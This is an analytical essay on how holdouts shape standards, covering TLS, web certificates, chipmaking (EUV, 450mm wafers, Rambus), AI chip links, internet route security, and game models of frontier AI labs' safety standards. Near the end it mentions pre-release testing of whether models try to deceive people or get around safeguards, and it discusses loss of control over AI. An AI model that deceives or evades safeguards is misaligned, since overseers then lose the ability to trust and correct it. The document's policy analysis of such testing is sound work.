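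Old network equipment came closer to stopping TLS 1.3 than the banks did. When Google and Mozilla tested the protocol in their browsers, some firewalls and proxies cut off connections they did not recognise. The makers of that equipment had not voted against the protocol, but their products could still block it, because users blame the browser when a page fails to load and no browser maker would ship a protocol that broke even a few per cent of connections. The working group solved this by making the opening messages look like those of TLS 1.2. They still carry the old version number, and the real one is in an added field that older equipment ignores.

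### What an implementer can impose

Apple could impose its limit because the dates are written in the certificate, so its software can read them and refuse the connection. With Do Not Track, the important step happened on an advertiser's server, which browsers could not inspect. The ETSI variant works for a similar reason. A browser maker can therefore impose only the rules its own software can check, but it can refuse any feature by leaving it out.

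The two powers also require different market shares. Microsoft, with nine-tenths of users, could stop XHTML by not implementing it. Apple, with a much smaller share, could shorten the lifetime of everyone's certificates because a website uses one certificate for all its visitors, so that certificate must satisfy the strictest browser. A small browser maker that tried the same thing would probably lose its users, who would see errors on sites that worked elsewhere. Apple limited that risk by giving six months' notice and exempting certificates that issuers had already signed.

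### Public rules in a few companies' hands

Critics object that this leaves a handful of companies to write rules for everyone who uses the web. Hickson (2004), for example, told a critic on the WHATWG's mailing list that its charter was not up for discussion. Anyone may now contribute, and an editor must answer substantive objections. But under WHATWG's *Workstream Policy*, the final appeal, even in a dispute with the four browser companies, goes to a steering group made up of those companies, which decides "in its sole discretion".

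A company that makes rules alone can also make them badly. *About upcoming limits on trusted certificates* (Wilson, 2020) gave Apple's written notice two weeks after the Bratislava meeting. By then, press reports had already confused people about whether existing certificates would stop working. Doug Beattie of GlobalSign replied that Apple's message, support article and published policy all differed, and that nobody could tell whether a longer-lasting certificate broke a rule or would merely fail to load. Mozilla's Kathleen Wilson wrote that she would have preferred the Forum to decide.

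Apple overrode the Forum's decision, but the issuers' vote represented the public no better than Apple's policy did. Issuers' customers are websites, while an outdated certificate puts the sites' visitors at risk. Those visitors had no vote either, and a browser maker has more reason than an issuer to care about them. If Apple had deferred to the ballot, the limit on certificate lifetimes would have stayed at 825 days for the sake of companies that did not want to change their routines. Removing browser makers' votes from the Forum would not have reduced their power, which comes from their software. The Forum can add notice, written reasons and a chance to bargain. In 2025 its members discussed the proposal for over two months and issuers obtained a later deadline, neither of which happened in 2020.

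The objection has more force when the browser maker stands to profit. Apple sells no certificates, but Google sells advertising, and when it planned to remove third-party cookies from Chrome, rival advertising companies complained that they would lose data while Google kept its own. The plan would have protected users' privacy, as Safari and Firefox already did, but it might also have strengthened a dominant company. Britain's competition authority took up the question itself rather than leaving it to a standards body. In 2022 it accepted legally binding commitments from Google on how it would make the change, including limits on its use of data and a role for the regulator before Google removed any cookies. Google later dropped the plan, and Chrome still accepts third-party cookies.

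## Semiconductor standards and suppliers that cannot be replaced

When advertisers ignored Do Not Track, Apple and Mozilla blocked tracking in their own browsers. Chip makers have fewer ways around a supplier that refuses to cooperate. The most advanced chips need a machine that only one company sells, and the industry took more than twenty years to bring it into production.

### Why chip makers share specifications

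Chips are made on wafers, discs of silicon that go through hundreds of processing steps in machines from many suppliers. The machines must all hold wafers of the same diameter, so a chip maker cannot change the diameter unless its toolmakers redesign their products together. Lithography, the step that prints the circuit, requires similar coordination. A lithography machine shines light through a mask, a plate that carries the pattern, onto a wafer coated with a light-sensitive chemical. Mask makers and chemical suppliers need to know the wavelength and the mask size years in advance.

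Finished chips need shared specifications too. A computer maker can buy memory from whichever company is cheapest that month only if every company's memory responds to the same commands with the same timing. Chips that work together on one problem need a common way to exchange data.

Some of these inputs come from very few suppliers because they are expensive to develop and few are sold. According to ASML's *Annual Report 2013*, the whole industry shipped 238 lithography machines that year, for about $5.6 billion. ASML, a Dutch company, shared the market with Nikon and, to a lesser degree, Canon. It bought its lenses and other critical optics from a single supplier, Zeiss, and either company had to give at least three years' notice to end their alliance. ASML's customers could not easily replace it, but ASML also had reason not to offend them, since one accounted for 39 per cent of its sales.

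### Paying ASML to share the risk

Shorter wavelengths of light print finer circuits. In 2012 the best machines used light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, and ASML was developing extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses 13.5 nanometres. EUV light has to travel in a vacuum and reflect off mirrors, because air and glass absorb it. The machine generates the light from a plasma of tin. Intel (2012) says its part in the first EUV consortium began in 1997. ASML had shipped test machines since 2010, but chip makers could not use EUV for mass production without a much better light source.

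ASML wanted its customers to share the risk that these machines would arrive late or not at all, but it had not refused to build them. On 9 July 2012 it invited its largest customers to buy shares and fund research, both for EUV and for machines that could handle 450-millimetre wafers instead of the usual 300-millimetre ones (ASML, 2012). Intel joined that day. TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips designed by others, joined on 5 August, and Samsung's commitment on 27 August completed the programme.

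| Customer | Stake in ASML | Price of the shares | Research money for EUV | Research money for 450 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | 15 per cent | about €2.51 billion | €276 million | €553 million |
| TSMC | 5 per cent | €838 million | €276 million | none |
| Samsung | 3 per cent | €503 million | €276 million | none |
| Total | 23 per cent | €3.85 billion | €828 million | €553 million |

The research money, to be paid between 2013 and 2017, averaged €276 million a year, nearly half of what ASML had spent on research in 2012. ASML passed the €3.85 billion for the shares on to its other shareholders rather than spending any of it on research, and reduced the number of their shares to match, so the total number of shares stayed the same. The customers' shares carried no votes except in exceptional circumstances, which kept Intel from steering a company that also supplied its rivals.

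ASML promised that every chip maker could buy the resulting machines, including those that had paid nothing. This would normally encourage free riding, but it was less of a problem because the three funders held ASML shares and would profit when it sold machines to everyone else. A 36 per cent rise in ASML's share price would cover their entire research contribution, leaving interest aside. Intel also promised to order machines in advance, so ASML had some assurance of sales as well as money for development.

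ASML also spent its own money on the bottleneck, buying Cymer, the leading maker of lithography light sources, in 2013. In June 2018, *Continued Scaling in Semiconductor Manufacturing with EUV Lithography* (Yen, 2018) still presented volume production as a target, though ASML expected the number of machines in use to double that year. By 2019, about seven years after the customers' investment and 22 after the first consortium, ASML described EUV as firmly established in its customers' plans and "entirely unique to ASML". ASML was already committed to EUV in 2012, so the customers' money probably brought production forward, but nobody can measure by how much.

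A chip maker could also adopt EUV on its own. The machines take the same 300 mm wafers as the rest of the factory, and a company can use them for a few layers of a chip and older machines for the rest. Intel is doing this again with High-NA EUV, a newer version that prints finer lines. ASML announced in 2026 that Intel already used it for selected layers of its 18A chips. Intel has campaigned for more than three years for a larger mask, which mask makers and several other kinds of supplier would have to support. It does not have to wait for those suppliers, because it fits its designs onto the existing six-inch mask or joins separately printed parts of a chip.

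### The 450 mm wafer

A 450 mm wafer has 2.25 times the area of a 300 mm one, so each wafer yields more than twice as many chips. Chip makers had already made a proportionally equal jump from 200 mm to 300 mm, which Intel (1999) expected to cut production costs by 30 per cent. According to SemiWiki, the equipment makers paid for that change.

Equipment suppliers again stood to pay much of the cost of moving to larger wafers, this time 450 mm. Fudzilla's *ASML pulls plug on new generation of computer chips* puts the budget of the Global 450 Consortium, which Intel, TSMC, Samsung, IBM and GlobalFoundries formed in New York State, at about $825 million over five years. Suppliers were to provide a little more than half, and the state pledged another $200 million. These sums covered a pilot line, but each toolmaker would also have to develop a full range of 450 mm products while continuing to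 improve its 300 mm ones for customers that did not want to switch.

*What Happened To 450mm?* (LaPedus, Sperling and Derbyshire, 2014) quotes Dave Hemker of the toolmaker Lam Research complaining that he was spending money "to cut my market size in half", because customers need half as many machines if each one produces twice as many chips. Hemker said he would be fine if he could charge twice as much, but that would remove much of the chip makers' saving. He also reported that memory makers had said they would never move to 450 mm, which he considered almost a deal breaker. Chip makers had doubts about cost too. *Chipmakers brake on large wafer technology* (Fudzilla, 2014) reports an estimate that the change could raise the price of a large factory from about $4 billion to as much as $10 billion. At the top of that range, a factory processing the same number of wafers would cost 2.5 times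 as much for 2.25 times the silicon.

ASML paused its 450 mm work in November 2013, and the project never recovered. The evidence suggests that ASML's customers, rather than ASML, were the indispensable holdouts. ASML wrote that it had acted "following our customers' decision", and Silicon Semiconductor's *WWK* reports that a spokesperson promised to resume once demand was clear. Chip makers that wanted the larger wafer also had a second supplier in Nikon, which was building a 450 mm lithography machine under a $350 million partnership with the consortium and planned to deliver it in April 2015.

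TSMC, one of those customers, had changed its mind about 450 mm wafers. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Shang-Yi Chiang* (2022), TSMC's former head of research recalls that in about March 2013 he advised its chief executive, Morris Chang, to drop them. Chiang thought larger wafers helped big companies squeeze out small ones, because toolmakers stop putting their best technology into machines for the old size. TSMC had used 300 mm wafers this way against smaller Taiwanese and Chinese rivals, but by 2013 its only serious competitors were Intel and Samsung, which were both larger.

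Chiang based his argument on estimates of research staff. TSMC had 6,000 research engineers and Intel perhaps 8,000. If the new wafer tied up 3,000 at each company, TSMC would have 3,000 left for everything else and Intel 5,000, so TSMC's available research staff would fall from three-quarters the size of Intel's to three-fifths. The large toolmakers Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA also told TSMC that they opposed the change.

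Chang held at least ten meetings before he agreed. He worried that an open refusal would make TSMC look backward, so the company announced that advanced technology was its priority. Chiang delivered that message in July 2013, at a private meeting ASML arranged for its three investors during a trade fair in San Francisco. Samsung's representatives said nothing, and Intel's technology chief, Bill Holt, left angry. An outsider judging TSMC's motives from its announcement would have thought they were technical, when they were competitive.

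van Gerven, in *TSMC pulled the plug on 450-mm wafers for fear of Intel*, accepts that this meeting led to ASML's pause. The dates fit, but Chiang was describing his own role nine years later, and he also remembers Intel dropping the project the next day. Intel's public statements were less final. Early in 2014 it told KitGuru's *Intel remains committed to 450mm wafers but there will be a delay* that it still expected to use the wafers late in the decade. TSMC stayed in the consortium for about two more years. Intel had other reasons to hesitate, including weak demand for PCs and an unused factory building. And since Samsung had made no commitment, TSMC may not have been the only company able to block the change.

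*Intel 450 mm wafers delayed until 2023, other SPIE News* reports that Intel refused to pay for the project alone, saying "we will not do it ourselves". Intel had spent perhaps $2 billion on 450 mm, by Chiang's estimate, and had promised ASML another €553 million. After the pause, the two companies discussed which other projects should receive the promised money.

### Rambus and the memory committee

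TSMC told its partners before they had built the factories, but Rambus, an American company that invents memory technology and licenses it to manufacturers, made its demands after the industry had committed itself. Rambus's founders filed a patent application in 1990 for a faster kind of DRAM, the main working memory in computers. In the early 1990s Rambus joined JEDEC, the standards body whose members write the specifications for memory chips, and it left in 1996. According to Quimbee's *Rambus Inc. v. FTC*, JEDEC's members approved a standard called SDRAM in 1993 and a faster one, DDR SDRAM, in 1998. DDR SDRAM included four technologies that Rambus later claimed as its own.

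Rambus did not tell the committee about its patents or applications on those technologies. It revealed them when it sued manufacturers that followed the standards. If it had disclosed them earlier, JEDEC's members could have asked for a licensing promise, as ETSI did with its FRAND policy, or chosen other technologies. By the time of the lawsuits, memory makers and the makers of chips that connect to memory had designed their products around the standards.

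The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, ruled unanimously on 2 August 2006 that Rambus had deceived JEDEC's members and that the deception had helped it acquire a monopoly. In February 2007 the commissioners ordered Rambus to license the patents and capped its royalties. They did not make the licences free because, as Mondaq's *Rambus Decision* explains, they lacked evidence that the committee would have chosen unpatented technology if it had known the truth.

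Because of that gap, the federal appeals court in Washington overturned the order on 22 April 2008, in an opinion by Judge Williams. If Rambus would have lost its place in the standard by speaking up, its silence had kept out competing technologies, which could break monopoly law. But the committee might have chosen the same inventions anyway and obtained a promise of reasonable royalties. In that case the silence had raised the price without excluding any competitor, and the court held that a lawful monopolist does not break monopoly law simply by using deception to charge more. The FTC had not shown which of these would have happened. Mondaq's *DC Circuit Reverses Federal Trade Commission in Important Standard Setting Case* notes that the result would have been the same even if Rambus had broken JEDEC's rules.

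The FTC asked the full court to rehear the case, and the court refused. The ruling makes it hard to use American monopoly law against a patent owner that conceals its patent interests while a standard is being drafted, because the agency must prove what the committee would have done if it had known. A standards body can protect its members more easily with a clear duty to disclose and a licensing promise that binds each participant on joining, but neither works against a patent owner that never joins.

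The European Commission obtained more from Rambus by negotiating. In December 2009 it accepted Rambus's binding commitment to cap its royalties for five years and to charge nothing for chips that followed the two older standards. By then those standards were 16 and 11 years old, and manufacturers had moved to newer kinds of memory.

### Links between AI chips

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, says that large AI models have grown to trillions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside them, so dozens of chips have to work as one large processor with shared memory. That requires much faster links than an ordinary network provides. For years, Nvidia's link, NVLink, connected only Nvidia's products to one another.

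Rival chip makers and their customers wanted an equivalent that nobody owned. In May 2024 AMD, Intel, Cisco, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and others formed a group without Nvidia to write one, called UALink. Its first specification, released on 8 April 2025, covers up to 1,024 chips in one group (UALink Consortium, 2025). The members could connect their own chips without Nvidia's consent, but they needed companies to make the switches that pass data between those chips, and switch makers would invest only if they expected enough orders.

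The next month Nvidia announced NVLink Fusion, which lets other companies connect their own chips to Nvidia's links. The largest phone maker in the charger example also had the option of opening its plug to other companies. Nvidia has not said that UALink prompted the offer, but it gave UALink's potential customers an alternative before they could buy any UALink hardware. ABI Research expected the first UALink products only at the end of 2026.

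Some of Nvidia's competitors are adopting its NVLink Fusion technology. *d-Matrix to use Nvidia NVLink Fusion tech in AI servers* (Holloway, 2026) reports that d-Matrix will use it to link its Raptor AI chips, and *NVIDIA NVLink Fusion* (Schilling) reports that the South Korean companies Rebellions and SK Telecom are doing the same with theirs. These companies get a working link sooner, but they depend on a competitor for it.

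The consortium published further specifications in 2026, but according to StorageNewsletter, its programmes for testing whether different companies' products work together were still only planned. In early December, the chip maker Marvell cancelled its native UALink switches. Its chief executive told investors that "Ethernet always wins", and Shilov (2026), in *UALink adopters drop the technology as Marvell cancels native UALink switches*, reports that the company will instead concentrate on Ethernet, the standard that already connects most data centres, including a version that carries UALink traffic over Ethernet equipment.

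Two and a half years after its founding, UALink has a specification, but fewer and fewer companies are willing to build to it. Interest in an alternative to Nvidia continues, even though the plan for new switches has not lasted. *Cornelis Mounts Scale-Up Challenge To Nvidia, Teases Potential Qualcomm Tie-Up* (Martin, 2026) reports that the networking company Cornelis raised $205 million in September, partly to develop an open competitor to NVLink, possibly with Qualcomm's backing.

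### When to pay a supplier and when to replace it

ASML stood to gain from selling EUV machines to everyone and worried mainly about the cost of failure, so three customers were able to win its cooperation by covering a large part of that cost. But Nvidia sells chips in competition with the companies that want an open link, so a payment large enough to win its support would have to make up for the sales it expected to lose to them. Payment would not easily have overcome TSMC's objection to 450 mm wafers either. Intel could have offered to pay more of the toolmakers' bills, but TSMC was worried about its own engineers and its position against Intel, and Intel could hardly compensate it for that without giving up the advantage it hoped to gain.

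Intel's €553 million also went to only one of the many suppliers that a 450 mm factory needed. A buyer can fix a single bottleneck by funding it, as long as the rest of the supply chain can use the result without changing much.

How long a substitute takes to arrive depends mostly on what already exists. UALink's members wrote their first specification in 11 months, but the switches have taken longer, and Ethernet is overtaking them because its suppliers already have factories and customers. JEDEC's members could have designed around Rambus at little cost in 1993, when they were still choosing between technologies on paper. A second source of EUV machines would take much longer, because a newcomer would have to repeat work that took 22 years and do so without Zeiss, which works in alliance with ASML, or Cymer, which ASML owns.

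## Why a safety standard changes what a holdout gains

Qualcomm wanted 3G to succeed, and Intel and ASML both wanted EUV machines to work. They could argue about terms because each expected to earn more once the technology spread. An AI lab, however, may be better off refusing a safety standard even if all its rivals comply. Two small games with invented numbers illustrate why.

### Two games with three players

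In the first game, three firms decide whether to adopt a compatibility standard, such as the common charger. Each pays 4 to adopt and gains 3 for every other firm that adopts. A firm that stays out gets nothing. A firm that adopts therefore gains 2 × 3 − 4 = 2 if both others adopt, loses 1 if only one does, and loses 4 if neither does. The game has two stable outcomes, one in which all three firms adopt and gain 2 each, and one in which none adopt.

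If one firm refuses after the others have joined, it gives up 2 and each of the others loses 1, so they would do better to drop out too. Every firm is indispensable, but a firm profits from refusing only if it has income to protect, as the largest phone maker does with its cables, or expects the others to pay it to join. The others would pay at most 4 in total, which is their whole gain.

In the second game, three labs decide whether to follow a safety standard. Complying lowers a lab's payoff by 4 because of testing and delay. Each lab that does not comply adds an expected harm of 9, which the three labs share equally.

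| Other labs that comply | Loss for a lab that complies | Loss for a lab that stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 4 | 3 |
| One | 7 | 6 |
| Neither | 10 | 9 |

A lab that stays out avoids a loss of 4 and takes on a loss of 3, whatever the others do. So every lab stays out and loses 9, although each would lose only 4 if all complied. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Barrett (1999), an economist who studies international agreements, writes that when the players meet only once, letting each choose for itself is "fatal to the collective good".

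In this game every lab wants to hold out, but none is indispensable. If two labs comply and the third refuses, the two lose 7 each, which is better than the 9 each would lose if all three refused. They could go ahead without the third lab, but they would need a way to enforce their agreement, because either would save 1 by breaking it. They could also pay the third lab a little over 1 to comply, because its refusal adds 3 to each of their losses. But any of the three could demand the same payment by refusing first.

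A penalty for staying out works better. With a penalty of 1.5, staying out costs 4.5, 7.5 or 10.5, depending on what the others do, while complying costs 4, 7 or 10. Any penalty above 1 makes complying less costly whatever the others do, so everybody complies and nobody incurs the penalty. A customer might impose one by withholding contracts, an insurer by refusing cover, or a cloud company by refusing computing time. Apple did so when its devices began to reject long-lived certificates, whereas advertisers faced no such penalty for ignoring Do Not Track.

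The penalty has to be larger if some of the harm falls on the public. If the public bears a third of the 9 in harm from each refusal, each lab bears 2 of the harm it causes and will comply only if the penalty exceeds 2. If the public bears two-thirds, the penalty must exceed 3. In that case, each lab loses 3 without a standard and 4 with one, so the labs would not agree to a standard even if the agreement were binding. Yet the three refusals do 27 of harm, and compliance would cost only 12. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, describes a similar conflict: a developer that slows down for safety bears a competitive cost, while the benefits go to society at large.

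### What the race adds

The safety game leaves out the commercial prize for being first. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs that each choose how much of their computing power to devote to making models more capable. A lab that finishes sooner is more likely to become the commercial leader, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three.

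Gan asks how large a cut in cumulative hazard, the danger added up month by month, would persuade a lab to accept one more month of delay. Under a rule that bound all the labs, a cut of 0.25 percentage points would justify the month. A racing lab would need a cut of 8.3 points. Of these, 0.25 reflect ordinary impatience for profit, 0.5 arise because each lab ignores the two-thirds of its hazard that falls on its rivals, and 7.5 come from the contest for the prize. Gan derived the last figure, rather than measuring it, by assuming that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research and calculating how strong the contest must be to make them do so.

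In the model's main scenario, the race carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If one lab slows to the pace a common rule would set, its rivals cut research only from 50 to 35 per cent of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent. If all three labs slow to that pace, it falls to 6 per cent. One lab's restraint therefore achieves 27 per cent of the common rule's reduction in risk, close to the third that a single complying lab achieves in the simple game.

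In Gan's model, a safety standard that does not limit the labs' speed also loses some of its effect because the labs race harder. When every lab must spend 25 per cent of its computing power on safety instead of 5, the chance of catastrophe falls only to about 54 per cent.

### Weakest links and total effort

A public good is something that people enjoy whether or not they helped provide it. In the safety game, each lab that complies reduces the harm by the same amount, so the amount of the good depends on total effort. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that other goods follow different rules. Under the weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution sets the level for everybody, which gives each contributor a veto. Under the best-shot rule, only the largest contribution affects the level.

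Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates the rules with a city's defences. If a wall's strength depends on all the work that went into it, the defence depends on total effort. If attackers can choose to strike at the lowest point, it depends on the weakest link. If the city has several walls, only the highest matters. Barrett's *Why cooperate?* similarly sorts the public goods that countries supply to the world.

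The rule matters because a weakest-link safety standard works like the common charger. Suppose there are three labs, and if any one refuses to comply, each of them loses 9, however many others refuse. If both of the others comply, a lab loses 4 by complying and 9 by refusing, so it complies. If one of the others has already refused, the lab loses 13 by complying and 9 by refusing, so it refuses too. Either all the labs comply or none does, and each of them is indispensable.

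Deliberate misuse of AI comes closest to this case. Someone who wants help with a pathogen or a cyberattack needs only one capable model without safeguards, and will look for the laxest lab. A lab whose models are too weak to help is not yet indispensable, but more labs become indispensable as the weaker ones catch up. Everyday errors, such as bad medical advice, add up across products, so they fit the total-effort rule.

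Economists model the loss of control over AI in both ways. Gan adds the labs' hazards together. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms whose shared risk depends on how far the more advanced one is ahead of safety research, so the less cautious firm can determine the risk for both. Gan's model is closer to the truth if every advanced system is a separate source of danger, and Fudenberg and Koh's is closer if most of the danger comes from going first.

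Safety research is closer to the best-shot rule, since one lab can find a method and publish it. A lab that contributes nothing cannot block the others, but each may wait for someone else to pay. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) suggests that compulsory insurance through a jointly owned insurer could make the industry fund this research together.

In laboratory experiments reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer found the least free riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under the best-shot rule, much as Hirshleifer's theory predicts. But their players moved in turn. Varian shows that when the second player can see the first player's choice, the weakest-link game has only one equilibrium, which is the most secure of the equilibria possible when both move at once. AI labs usually cannot see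 one another's safety work so clearly.

They also do not know how much safety work is enough. In *One bad apple spoils the barrel?*, Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024) ran experiments in which groups had to reach a target without knowing exactly where it lay. The uncertainty did the most damage under the weakest-link rule, because nobody could make up for one person's low contribution. Adding participants also makes a weakest-link system less reliable in Varian's model, since the participant with the highest cost of effort determines its reliability, and a larger group is more likely to include someone whose cost is very high.

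### Route security on the internet

Internet routing has had standards of both kinds. The internet consists of about 75,000 independent networks, which announce to their neighbours the blocks of addresses they can reach. The protocol they use does not check these announcements, so a network can announce someone else's addresses, by mistake or to intercept the traffic.

The main defence has two steps. First, the holder of a block of addresses signs a record in the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI) stating which network may announce the block. Other networks then check announcements against these records and drop those that do not match, which is called route-origin validation. *A path forward* (Clark, Testart and colleagues, 2023) points out that the first step gives a network no security unless others take the second. A network that validates spends its own time and money, while much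 of the benefit goes to others. *Routing security in APAC* (2026), from the Asia-Pacific internet registry APNIC, adds that operators often postpone validation for fear of dropping legitimate traffic.

Adoption was slow, as the safety game predicts. The IETF specified validation in 2013, but until 2019 there was little evidence that internet providers used it. By late 2022 AT&T, Comcast and several other large networks had begun to drop invalid announcements. *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone*, published by the North American Network Operators' Group (NANOG), reports that all but a couple of the largest transit networks, which carry traffic for other networks, were rejecting them.

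Registration has grown steadily. In October 2023 about 46 per cent of routes for IPv4, the older kind of internet address, had a valid record, and CableLabs (2026) put coverage at more than 60 per cent in March. Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes, But Four Attack Classes Slip Right Past* (2026) cites a count by the network operator Hurricane Electric that found records for 67.43 per cent of announced routes on 29 June. Some of the latest growth came from China, where the national registry published records for the big carriers. Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs* reports that coverage there rose from 4 to 81 per cent between April and July 2026.

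Validation lags behind. *Beyond origin validation* (Servillo, Spadaccino and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of more than 28,000 networks in which 36.2 per cent did no validation and only 12.3 per cent had full protection. Clark and colleagues give the same 12.3 per cent for tests that ended in September 2023, so the figures are probably three years old.

Kentik finds that invalid routes rarely reach more than a third of the internet, because major networks reject them. A large transit network that rejects these routes also protects thousands of customers that don't validate routes themselves. The small networks that refuse to validate routes are therefore dispensable, while the largest networks are nearly indispensable.

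The game may also explain why large networks might move first. A lab that bore half of the 9 in damage it caused would lose 4.5 by staying out, so it would comply without any penalty. A network that carries a large share of the world's traffic likewise suffers more of the damage from false routes. Clark and colleagues offer the simpler explanation that large networks have the technical staff.

BGPsec, a more ambitious standard, follows the weakest-link rule. It protects an announcement's whole path, but a single network on the path that has not adopted it strips out the security information. The IETF published BGPsec in 2017, and Servillo and colleagues call it "essentially undeployed". They conclude that designs requiring universal adoption have a poor record.

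Some network operators have also tried a promise without a penalty. In 2014 they founded MANRS, a voluntary scheme whose members promise to register their addresses and filter out false routes. By May 2023 it covered about 1.3 per cent of networks, and independent tests a year earlier found that 16 per cent of member providers did not filter as promised. The scheme may still have helped some members. China Telecom joined in late 2020 after several major routing leaks, and Kentik reports no major leaks involving a Chinese carrier since.

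Clark and colleagues instead propose a connected zone of committed networks that also protects every customer attached directly to it, so that a provider could win business by joining.

### The case for private standards

Mueller and Yoo (2025) argue in *Taking Standards Seriously* that voluntary standards written by companies, researchers and civil society are the best available way to govern AI. They compare these standards with regulation as it works in practice. Making a rule can take years, and agencies compete for staff with firms that pay new AI PhDs up to $800,000. Private standards can also cross borders easily, and participants who dislike one standards body can leave for another, as the founders of the W3C left the IETF.

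These are good reasons to let private bodies write the standards, but they explain less about why a lab would follow one. Mueller and Yoo concede that compatibility standards reward adopters, while other standards, such as those against algorithmic bias, can impose costs with no immediate return. They answer that companies also face the threat of regulation, legal liability and public anger.

The threat of regulation is weaker than it looks. In the safety game, a law that made all three labs comply would leave each with a loss of 4 instead of 9, so they should welcome it. The threat works only if lawmakers would impose something more burdensome than the standard. Even then, the law would burden every lab, including those that had complied, so a lab deciding whether to refuse would again ignore most of the damage because it falls on the others.

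Liability is better targeted, because it falls on the lab that caused the harm. The other two labs bear 6 of every 9 units of harm, and a court could reverse the refusing lab's choice by making it pay only a little more than a sixth of that 6. Varian finds that, for weakest-link systems, courts should ask whether each party took a set level of care, because making every party pay for any failure does not work in general. A published standard could set that level, and Mueller and Yoo note that following one can already serve as evidence of reasonable care.

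But courts have to trace the harm first. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. And no lab could pay in full for a catastrophe. People will be angry at a lab for choosing the weaker standard only if they notice, which is easier when a chatbot insults customers than when a lab quietly skips a test. The same report finds that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but that there is limited evidence of how well these work over time.

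Mueller and Yoo leave the government a role, including enforcing commitments and correcting market failures. Their case allows for a penalty from outside the standards body, and probably needs one for standards that mainly protect other people. The laws that could impose such penalties also have holdouts.

### Where the games mislead

The safety game assumes that compliance is purely a cost. If a safer model wins a lab extra business worth more than 1, the lab gains by complying even without a penalty. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies a language model to competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. Bad advice from the chatbot costs an agency money, and competition generally leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise their joint profit. The supplier may still spend too little, because it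 receives only part of the gain through its fees. In Tsoy's model, a legal minimum raises safety, although a strict one might drive the supplier out of the market.

Tsoy's model covers everyday errors but not catastrophic risks. A travel agency using an AI system can count complaints, but it can't observe the chance that a lab will lose control of a future system. Customers can therefore reward a lab for reducing everyday errors much more easily than for reducing catastrophic risks.

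The game also has only one round, whereas labs choose again every month and can respond to one another. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the firms can keep adjusting their speed, and a disaster would end both firms' profits. When the danger is low, racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint by both firms is not. At intermediate levels, the firms may race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other. When the danger is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium. Similarly, a lab in the safety game no longer gains by refusing if the harm from each refusal rises above 12, because its own third of that harm then exceeds the 4 it saves.

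Such restraint depends on firms being able to see what their rivals are doing. Fudenberg and Koh find that it is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until release, because a firm can build a longer lead before its rival responds. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) also models firms facing a common disaster. When the danger in the model is high enough, each firm would stop if and only if its rivals did. If the firms cannot monitor one another properly, they end up in a war of attrition, like the sponsors of rival proposals in a standards committee, except that the danger continues while they wait.

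## Frontier labs and the attempt to set common safety standards

In late July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which described their employers as stuck in something like the safety game. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the signatories, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, wrote that "intense competitive pressure" kept any lab from slowing down alone. The companies' chief executives had begun to propose common rules a few weeks earlier. By December the companies had a plan for a standards body and a voluntary accord with the White House, but no common standard with a penalty for ignoring it.

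### A FINRA for AI

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google's AI lab DeepMind, published the most detailed plan for a standards body on 14 July. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he proposed that the United States set up an organisation like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers. The new organisation would set thresholds on a group of benchmarks, and any model that passed them would count as a frontier model. The developer would share the model up to 30 days before release so that testers could check whether it helped with cyberattacks or biological weapons and whether it tried to deceive people or get around its safeguards.

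Sharing would be voluntary at first. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. The rule could cover foreign models and open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Developers of weaker models would be exempt. Industry would pay most of the cost, and the board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. In a serious enough situation, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the labs.

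Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that Hassabis wanted the body running before the end of the year and said that the other lab leaders agreed with him at a high level. They disagreed about who should have final authority. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wanted a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with the power from its first day to block a release. Sam Altman of OpenAI preferred a US-led international forum, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would use access to models and markets to obtain compliance.

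Elon Musk, whose lab xAI is now part of SpaceX, suggested that competitors review each other's models for a week or two before release. He argued that officials lack the technical understanding and that rivals have an incentive to "keep the others honest" (Huamani, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*). But rivals also have an incentive to find faults that delay a competitor, so someone else would have to judge their objections.

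Delaying a release is expensive because a lab recovers much of a model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up, as the policy analyst Dean Ball points out (quoted in Willison 2026). If that period lasts four months, a lab that waits 30 days while its rivals do not loses a quarter of it. If every lab waits 30 days, they release in the same order as before and each keeps most of its four months. A review required of every lab therefore costs each one much less than a review it undertakes alone, so a lab has good reason to want the rule and to insist that its rivals accept it first.

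### Why brokers join

FINRA writes and enforces rules for brokers and licenses the people who work for them. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) describes it as a private non-profit that is funded by its members' fees and answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency. Under the Securities Exchange Act, a firm that trades securities with the public generally has to belong to FINRA. Expulsion therefore puts a firm out of business, so a broker can object to a FINRA rule but can't hold out against it.

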